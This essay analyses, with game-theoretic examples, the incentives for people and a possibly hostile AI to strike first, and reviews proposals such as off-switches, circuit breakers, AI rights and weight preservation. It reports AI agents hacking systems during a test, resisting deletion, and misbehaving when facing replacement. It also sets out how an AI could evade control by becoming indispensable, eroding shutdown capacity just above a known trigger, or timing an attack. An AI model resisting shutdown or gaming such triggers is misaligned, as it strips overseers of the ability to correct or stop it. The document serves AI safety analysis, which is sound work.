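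A halt can last for weeks and still achieve little. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would put off training its next model until January to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

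None of these systems is known to have resisted being halted. In each case, the people in charge only had to change what ran on computers they still controlled. Anthropic withdrew its models less than five hours after receiving the letter, but we can't infer from this how fast people could stop an AI that resisted.

### What people could do against an AI that resisted

If an AI had spread beyond its owner's computers, people would have to attack what it needs to run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five such things: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. It proposes different responses to adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones. In an accidental incident, for example, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people could intervene, and breaking the connections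 between them would end the problem. An adversarial AI would adapt to the response, so people would have to escalate.

| Severity | Response to an adversarial AI | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Watch it more closely, isolate it, use other AIs against it | Automatic off-switches, isolation, human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Shut down networks, deny it computers, coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
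| Class 2 | Shut down power and factories, accepting catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries, disconnecting shared infrastructure |

Gruetzemacher leaves the detection and verification of incidents out of the framework. But people can't choose the right column without knowing what kind of incident they face, and the engineers don't know that. OpenAI's agents would have been hard to classify in June because they were breaking into systems, as an adversary would, but to pass a test.

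In a 2025 analysis for RAND, Michael Vermeer considers three global measures against a rogue AI: using specialized AI against it, shutting down the internet, and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to produce an electromagnetic pulse. These measures differ greatly in how much they could achieve and in the damage they would cause.

Specialized AI would do the least damage if it worked. It could search networks for copies of the rogue system and delete them or take over the machines they run on. But it would have to beat a system that might be more capable. It would also need wide access to other people's computers, so a mistake could disable hospitals or banks, and people would have to trust it not to go rogue too.

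An internet shutdown would stop copies of the AI from coordinating, moving to new machines or hiring people online, but not from running in a data centre with its own power supply if they were already there. The shutdown would also cut off payments, deliveries and much of the communication people would need to organize the response. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe.

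The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space can damage electronics and power grids over a very large area. In 1962, an American test put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. But the pulse would hit hospitals and water pumps as well as the AI, while a shielded data centre might survive. Covering the whole world would take many explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for a first strike, which could start a use-it-or-lose-it crisis between countries.

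Gruetzemacher argues that even after containing the AI, people would have to eliminate the threat before they restored service, because the AI might have left dormant copies on devices around the world and could start again once the networks came back. A country might survive a day without the internet fairly well, but it would suffer much more if it had to stay offline until someone had checked every server.

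### How the cost of a shutdown changes the timing

Leaders should want strong evidence before they shut down a power grid, so they are unlikely to use the extreme measures hastily. The engineers' 11% threshold, for example, was based on a loss of 5 from a shutdown. If the loss were 40, they should wait unless the chance of hostility were above 50%.

Withdrawing AI systems becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on them. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models or on a competitor's, but a government that feared all advanced AI systems would have to withdraw those substitutes too. Anthropic objected that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop every company from releasing new models. As firms give up the staff and procedures they used before AI, shutting down even one system will do more harm. Gruetzemacher counts extreme dependence as a form of accidental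 loss of control, because people might lose essential skills or be unable to agree to switch the systems off.

People who foresee growing dependence on an AI have a reason to act earlier. If a shutdown would do 5 units of harm today and 40 after the delay, the probability of hostility needed to justify a shutdown today falls from 11% to about 6%. If they wait anyway, and then expect to lose another 40 percentage points of shutdown capacity, the threshold becomes 50%. A 20% chance that the AI is hostile would therefore have justified a shutdown at the start, but no longer would.

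An AI could take advantage of this by making itself useful and waiting until nobody was willing to shut it down. It then wouldn't have to hide copies of itself or disable an off-switch. The companies and governments that depended on it would still have the technical means to stop it, but their threats to do so would no longer be credible.

### Whether people respond to warnings

Many people expect a frightening incident to change how governments treat AI. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim writes that a crisis moves Congress to act as nothing else does, and suggests that it might count as a crisis if the White House alone decides who may use an AI model. An extreme reaction also has precedent. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States responded to the attacks of September 11 by overthrowing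 the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse.

The supplement nevertheless predicts that people will explain most warnings away. AI models have already lied to researchers and tried to escape in tests, and the public has mostly been unconcerned. Each incident was easy to dismiss because of some feature, such as a contrived test or a low success rate, and after a few incidents the next one is no longer news. A disaster might even speed up AI development. If terrorists used an AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

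The supplement also cites COVID-19. As of August 2025, the riskiest research on viruses continued largely unrestricted, even though the pandemic may have begun with a laboratory leak. Researchers still dispute that origin, but one might have expected the possibility alone to end this research, which few scientists do and which has had little benefit.

The summer's events involving OpenAI give each side some support. The company stopped training for two weeks, which the pessimists might not have predicted. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI identified its models as the intruders. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security orders it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill's draft was dated July 13, before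 the public knew about the breach. The incident helped people who already had a proposal, much in line with the prediction in the supplement. OpenAI was releasing new models again by September.

The bill would also require companies to report certain dangerous incidents, but only those that happen outside structured testing. The bill names the Hugging Face breach as an example, but might not have required OpenAI to report it, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test.

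The speed of these decisions seems to have depended more on who would lose by stopping the AI than on how dangerous it was. The Commerce Department stopped another organization's product within hours of its ultimatum, on disputed evidence. OpenAI, which would have had to interrupt its own work, let a flagged test run for a week. It was more cautious with GPT-6.1 Astra, when it had other models to sell. This fits Salib and Goldstein's point that a company's incentives can differ from everyone else's, but five decisions by two companies and one government are too few to establish a general rule, and they are only the ones that became public. As with Reiter's count of preemptive wars, nobody has a list of the occasions when someone saw a warning and did nothing.

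If the pattern holds, people are most likely to act hastily against an AI that is easy to replace and whose maker has powerful enemies. They are most likely to act too late against one that its owner depends on, especially if the owner is losing control of it in small steps that each look like a technical fault. The AI in the opening example is of the second kind.

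## Ways to weaken the incentive to act first

In 1960, Schelling described a new kind of arms control that protected each side's retaliatory weapons instead of abolishing them. It aimed to make those weapons "less in need of striking quickly" and less useful for a surprise attack. Proposals about people and AI can likewise be judged by whether they make it safer for both sides to wait, because protecting people by putting the AI in more danger may only change which side acts first.

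It can be hard to tell whether a proposal would weaken or strengthen the incentive to act first. Schelling noted that missile submarines are stabilizing if they are mainly good at surviving an attack, but destabilizing if mainly good at getting close enough to strike without warning. The effect can also change, as when a satellite built to warn of attacks turns out to be useful for finding targets.

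### An off-switch that lasts

A country with missiles in submarines or hardened silos loses little by waiting to see whether an alarm is real. People would be in a similar position if an AI couldn't weaken their ability to shut it down. If the engineers in the opening example could keep their chance of a successful shutdown from falling below 85%, the chance of hostility needed to justify an immediate shutdown would rise from 11% to 50%.

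Gruetzemacher suggests relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent AI couldn't get around. For example, autonomous machines could have hardware that runs only with cryptographic authorization, and people could keep physical switches that quickly cut the power.

The main objection to a lasting off-switch is that it keeps threatening the AI. A submarine can protect its owner without endangering the enemy's submarines, but an off-switch directly threatens the AI. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of a shutdown attempt at each step, a far-sighted AI would attack if its chance of success was at least about 56% when the switch was 40% reliable, but only about 36% when it was 90% reliable.

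However, people who can wait may also try to shut the AI down less often. If the chance of a shutdown attempt fell to 0.5% per step, the AI facing the reliable switch would need about a 70% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. A better switch would also make an attack less likely to succeed. So a durable switch can reassure both sides, but only if people use the extra time to investigate, and it won't reassure the AI if its owner replaces it every year anyway.

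The timing of the switch's installation also matters. Suppose a far-sighted AI has a 60% chance of taking over, faces a 1% shutdown rate, and expects its chance to rise to 80% within 50 steps. It does best to wait, but if people announce that new switches will cut its chance to 20% by then, it does better to attack now. People should therefore install durable switches before an AI has a realistic chance of taking over.

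Gruetzemacher also recommends protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity, so that an emergency shutdown would do less harm. Leaders would then be more willing to order one, which should help deter an AI. But they could also act too quickly. For the engineers, reducing a shutdown's harm from 40 to 5 would lower the threshold for acting immediately from 50% to 11%. Reducing the harm from shutdowns is safer once the switch is durable, because people then have no deadline for using it.

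Salib and Goldstein also suggest retaliating with a "dead-hand" system that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips in an emergency. This might harm an AI much more than people, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware. In their original game, an AI gets a payoff of 5,000 from a successful surprise attack and 3,000 from peace, so it would prefer peace if the system destroyed more than 40% of its winnings. People would gain little by using the system first, so it would threaten an AI less than an off-switch does. But an AI with a large stock of chips might not be deterred, and a false alarm could wreck the advanced chip industry.

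### Deciding in advance

People could also agree before a crisis on how to respond to particular warning signs. The company in the opening example might decide to freeze the AI's access rights for a week if it finds an unexplained copy, and to shut the AI down only if the engineers can't remove the copy. The company would be less likely to panic, and the AI would know that one suspicious event wouldn't lead straight to its deletion.

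For an AI that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe measures, each requiring approval from more senior officials than the last. For accidents, he prefers automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they leave their safe range. Companies could install similar devices for AI now without much political difficulty.

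Automatic responses can make waiting safer when an AI acts faster than people can meet. In the earlier example, managers who needed an hour to meet had reason to shut an AI down early once the chance that it was hostile reached 9%. If a circuit breaker responded within seconds and kept their chance of stopping an attack at 80%, that threshold would rise to 33%.

The drawback of circuit breakers is that they can trip by mistake. If one checked an AI every hour and wrongly tripped once in 10,000 checks, it would produce almost one false alarm a year. If a real emergency happened once a decade, only about one alarm in ten would be real. This might be acceptable if each alarm paused a chatbot for ten minutes, but not if it cut off a country's electricity.

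Gruetzemacher therefore considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the most severe measures, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He makes an exception for extreme cases in which an AI has already damaged people's ability to respond. He also suggests that operators might need a default plan if they can't reach anyone in charge. Like Eisenhower's advance authorization, such a plan could be triggered by mistake, because a broken telephone line can look like an attack.

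Gruetzemacher recommends designing circuit breakers so that tampering with them disconnects the AI. The AI would then gain less by disabling a breaker, but an ordinary fault could also disconnect it.

A known trigger is also easier for an AI to plan around. If people promise to act only when shutdown capacity falls below 70%, a patient AI can reduce it from 90% to 71% and stop. Keeping the rule secret would make this harder, but it would also remove the reassurance the rule was meant to give.

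An AI might also cross the line by accident, for example by making a backup. If the rule then required permanent deletion, a far-sighted AI would have almost nothing to lose and would attack even if its chance of success were only slightly above 1%. A mild, reversible first response is safer. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, AI agents blocked permanent deletion twice as often as they blocked a restriction that preserved their data.

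### Making shutdown less of a loss

Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs basic negative rights, such as the right not to be deleted or given new goals without their consent. An AI's owner could still require it to work almost all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people choose whether to exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI chooses whether to attack or obey.

| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
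|---|---|---|
| People exploit the AI | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| People leave it alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. An exploited AI gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Both sides do better this way than in a war, but leaving the AI alone would be dangerous for people, because it would then do better by attacking.

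The peace is also fragile. Without rights, people get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, which gets nothing. The rights transfer 1,500 of this to the AI. The transfer must be more than 1,000, or the AI will attack, and less than 2,000, or people will prefer to leave the AI alone. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because it would have to be more than 1,000 to satisfy the AI and less than 999 to keep people's payoff above 3,000.

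Negative rights may work better in an assurance game, a case Salib and Goldstein don't examine here. In the earlier variant of their game, where war damage cuts the value of a surprise attack to 2,500, each side does better to attack if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is above one-third. Suppose rights moved 500 from people who attacked a peaceful AI to the AI. People would gain less by attacking and the AI would lose less by waiting, so both thresholds would rise to one-half. Rights that can easily fail in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore reduce the pressure on both sides to attack when fear is the main problem.

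Giving the AI rights weakens its incentive to act first only if it believes that people will respect those rights. Salib and Goldstein give two reasons why it might doubt this. The rights cost people money, so people will be tempted to violate them. And if people expect the AI to become stronger, they have a reason to abandon the rights and attack while they can still win.

#### Keeping retired models

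Anthropic took a small step in this direction with its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases to the public or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them, but did not commit to acting on their preferences. One of its reasons was safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praises these steps as going beyond anything its author had seen at other AI companies.

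Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and the company gave it a newsletter after it asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model.

Preserving an AI's weights after shutdown could greatly weaken its incentive to attack first, if it cares about running again. Suppose a far-sighted AI expects to be shut down at the next step, but thinks there is a 20% chance that people will soon restart it permanently, and that a failed attack would destroy this chance. It would then need about a 21% chance of success to justify attacking, instead of about 1% if it had no hope of a restart. People would also give up little by storing the weights, because the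 weights can't do anything until someone runs them.

But an AI that wants to finish a task gets little from being stored while the task goes undone. Even an AI that wants to survive has to trust the company to keep its weights, remain in business and eventually run it again.

### Giving AIs something to trade for

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. At present, its owner could take the computing time back, and no court would help the AI.

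They model each trade as a small prisoner's dilemma. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so the two don't trade and each gets 1. If a court can enforce their contract, a cheater gets only 2 while an honest trade gives each side 3, so both keep their word. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small trades, and after the 1,667 rounds mentioned earlier, their gains add up to more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

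This calculation gives future trades their full value. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting them would generally just require more trades, but it could mean that no number of trades would be enough. If a trade one round away is worth 99% as much as a trade now, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 300 today. At that discount rate, each trade would have to be worth more than 50 to make trading better than a surprise attack.

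Fear of a shutdown or war also lowers the expected value of future trade. If there were a 0.1% chance after each trade that one of these would end the relationship, the expected value of all the trades would be only 3,000, even without discounting. So trade can add stability only if the relationship is already somewhat stable. Trade also discourages an attack only if neither side knows when the trading will end. An AI with a fixed replacement date would have less to lose by attacking as the date approached.

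Real trade might be worth much more than the model assumes, and Abbink and colleagues found far fewer strikes in their experiment when players could trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even to AIs that outperformed them at every task. An AI might still pay people to maintain its servers so that it could spend its own time on something more valuable. It would lose this reason to trade if keeping people alive used energy that it needed more than their work, or if people had nothing left to offer.

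The most serious objection is that rights could make a hostile AI stronger. The AI could behave well, save its earnings, and buy weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is practically certain without rights in their model, so the worst that rights can do is delay it and make it more destructive. That reply is weaker if the two sides start in an assurance game, where peace is possible without these rights. Granting them could then create a danger that people had not already faced.

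Trade could also give people a new reason to act sooner. If the AI's purchases were about to reduce people's shutdown capacity from 90% to 70%, they should act even if the chance that the AI is hostile is only 20%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the AI's rights. For example, an AI wouldn't be allowed to improve itself without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since many violations would do no immediate harm.

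They would also grant the rights before AIs become dangerous. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so giving up some of it to the AI would be a sign that they meant to cooperate.

### Measuring AIs and slowing their growth

Disagreement about who would win can rule out a peaceful settlement. To reduce it, Goldstein proposes better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, war games involving AI systems, and more research into how AIs work internally. He also suggests designing AIs to analyze evidence more like people do. In the earlier bargaining example, a deal would become possible if a test led the AI to lower its estimate of its chance of winning from 40% to 30%.

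More accurate information can also give either side a reason to act now, though. A test might show people that they are about to lose control much sooner than they had thought, or show the AI that it could already win. Measurement makes war less likely when the reason for fighting is a mistake, but it can't remove a real advantage in striking first.

Goldstein addresses that advantage more directly by proposing to limit how fast AIs improve and to prevent them from improving other AIs. People have less reason to fight now if they expect a smaller shift in power, so these limits could make it safer to wait. They could also reassure an existing AI if they delayed the more capable model that was going to replace it.

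But a cap on an AI's power takes away future power it may want. An AI that has been waiting for better odds could attack when it learns that they won't improve, just as it might if people announced stronger off-switches. Caps are safer if people impose them while the AI is still too weak to have a reasonable chance of success.

### Promises that the other side can check

Promises would help more if each side could check that the other was keeping them. People have made more progress on checking AIs than on letting AIs check people. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must prove that an action respects an agreement before taking it. A program checks each step of the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. People therefore don't have to trust the agent's motives, but they must correctly describe what its tools can do. The system also can't restrain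 a copy of the AI running somewhere without the checker.

Without such a check, an AI's promise may be worth little. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tracked AI agents' promises to send money or goods in simulated markets. The agents kept only 31.5% of 467 promises in ordinary emails, compared with 56.9% of 58 promises in emails that the researchers had labelled misaligned, so a friendly message didn't mean that an agent was reliable. The agents may have forgotten many of their promises, but that doesn't make it safer to depend on them.

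AIs have good reasons to distrust people too. Developers control much of what an AI sees and routinely lie to it in tests, including the blackmail tests by Lynch and colleagues. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a phrase that a company would use only when it was telling an AI the truth. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this into a policy under which the company would block other people from using the phrase, log every use and publish a quarterly report. The company would also save the weights of AIs it had used, so that it could later compensate any that had suffered by helping it.

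The honesty policy would limit some useful research. Forethought notes that researchers learn how AIs behave by putting them in strange, invented situations. If researchers keep making false offers in those situations, an AI may suspect that the honesty policy is itself part of a test, but if they stop, they may miss signs that the AI is dangerous.

Redwood Research points out that people would also have to offer more generous terms to an AI that doubted their word. For example, an AI that would accept a guaranteed payment of 10 should hold out for 40 if it thinks there is a 25% chance that people will pay. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon. Such deals would suit an AI that expects to be replaced, although they can't guarantee its future.

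The ability to make firm commitments could even cause a war. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers two AIs that can prove to each other how they will bargain. If one commits to taking at least 70% of a resource and the other to taking at least 50%, they can't both get what they demand, so they may fight. An AI could similarly commit to attacking whenever it detected a shutdown attempt. That might deter people from trying to shut it down, but a false alarm would also trigger an attack.

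### Whether people should let the AI survive

Nuclear stability depends on each side being able to survive an attack and retaliate. It doesn't require either side to like or trust the other. Schelling thought open distrust might even help rivals see what they had in common. An equivalent arrangement with an AI would give it computers that people couldn't shut down. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, because a clear boundary could limit a war. Data centres there could protect the AI from attack, as hardened silos protect missiles.

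Many people would refuse to give a misaligned AI secure computers, with good reason. The AI would have less to fear, but people would have lost much of their ability to stop it if it attacked anyway. The United States had no easy way to destroy Soviet missile submarines, so it accepted that they would survive. People can still delete most AIs easily, so they would be choosing to give up an advantage.

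Whether that choice made sense would depend on why the AI might attack. In the earlier example, 20% of AIs would attack only if they feared a shutdown. If secure computers removed this fear but reduced people's shutdown capacity from 90% to 40%, and another 4% of AIs would attack whatever people did, the expected loss from giving the AI secure computers would be 2.6. An immediate shutdown during a mutual panic would have an expected loss of 7.4, but it would be the better choice if more than about 13% of AIs would attack regardless.

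People might hope to give the AI security and withdraw it if the AI became dangerous. Salib and Goldstein expect that after an attempted takeover, people would override AI rights without much difficulty. That makes granting the rights less risky. But it also makes them less reassuring to an AI that fears people might panic, because the AI would know that people could cancel its rights in a panic.

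The alternative is to avoid building an AI that is both misaligned and powerful enough to need such a guarantee. Salib and Goldstein think a ban on these systems might be wise until researchers can make them safe, but they expect politics and rivalry between countries to make it hard to achieve.
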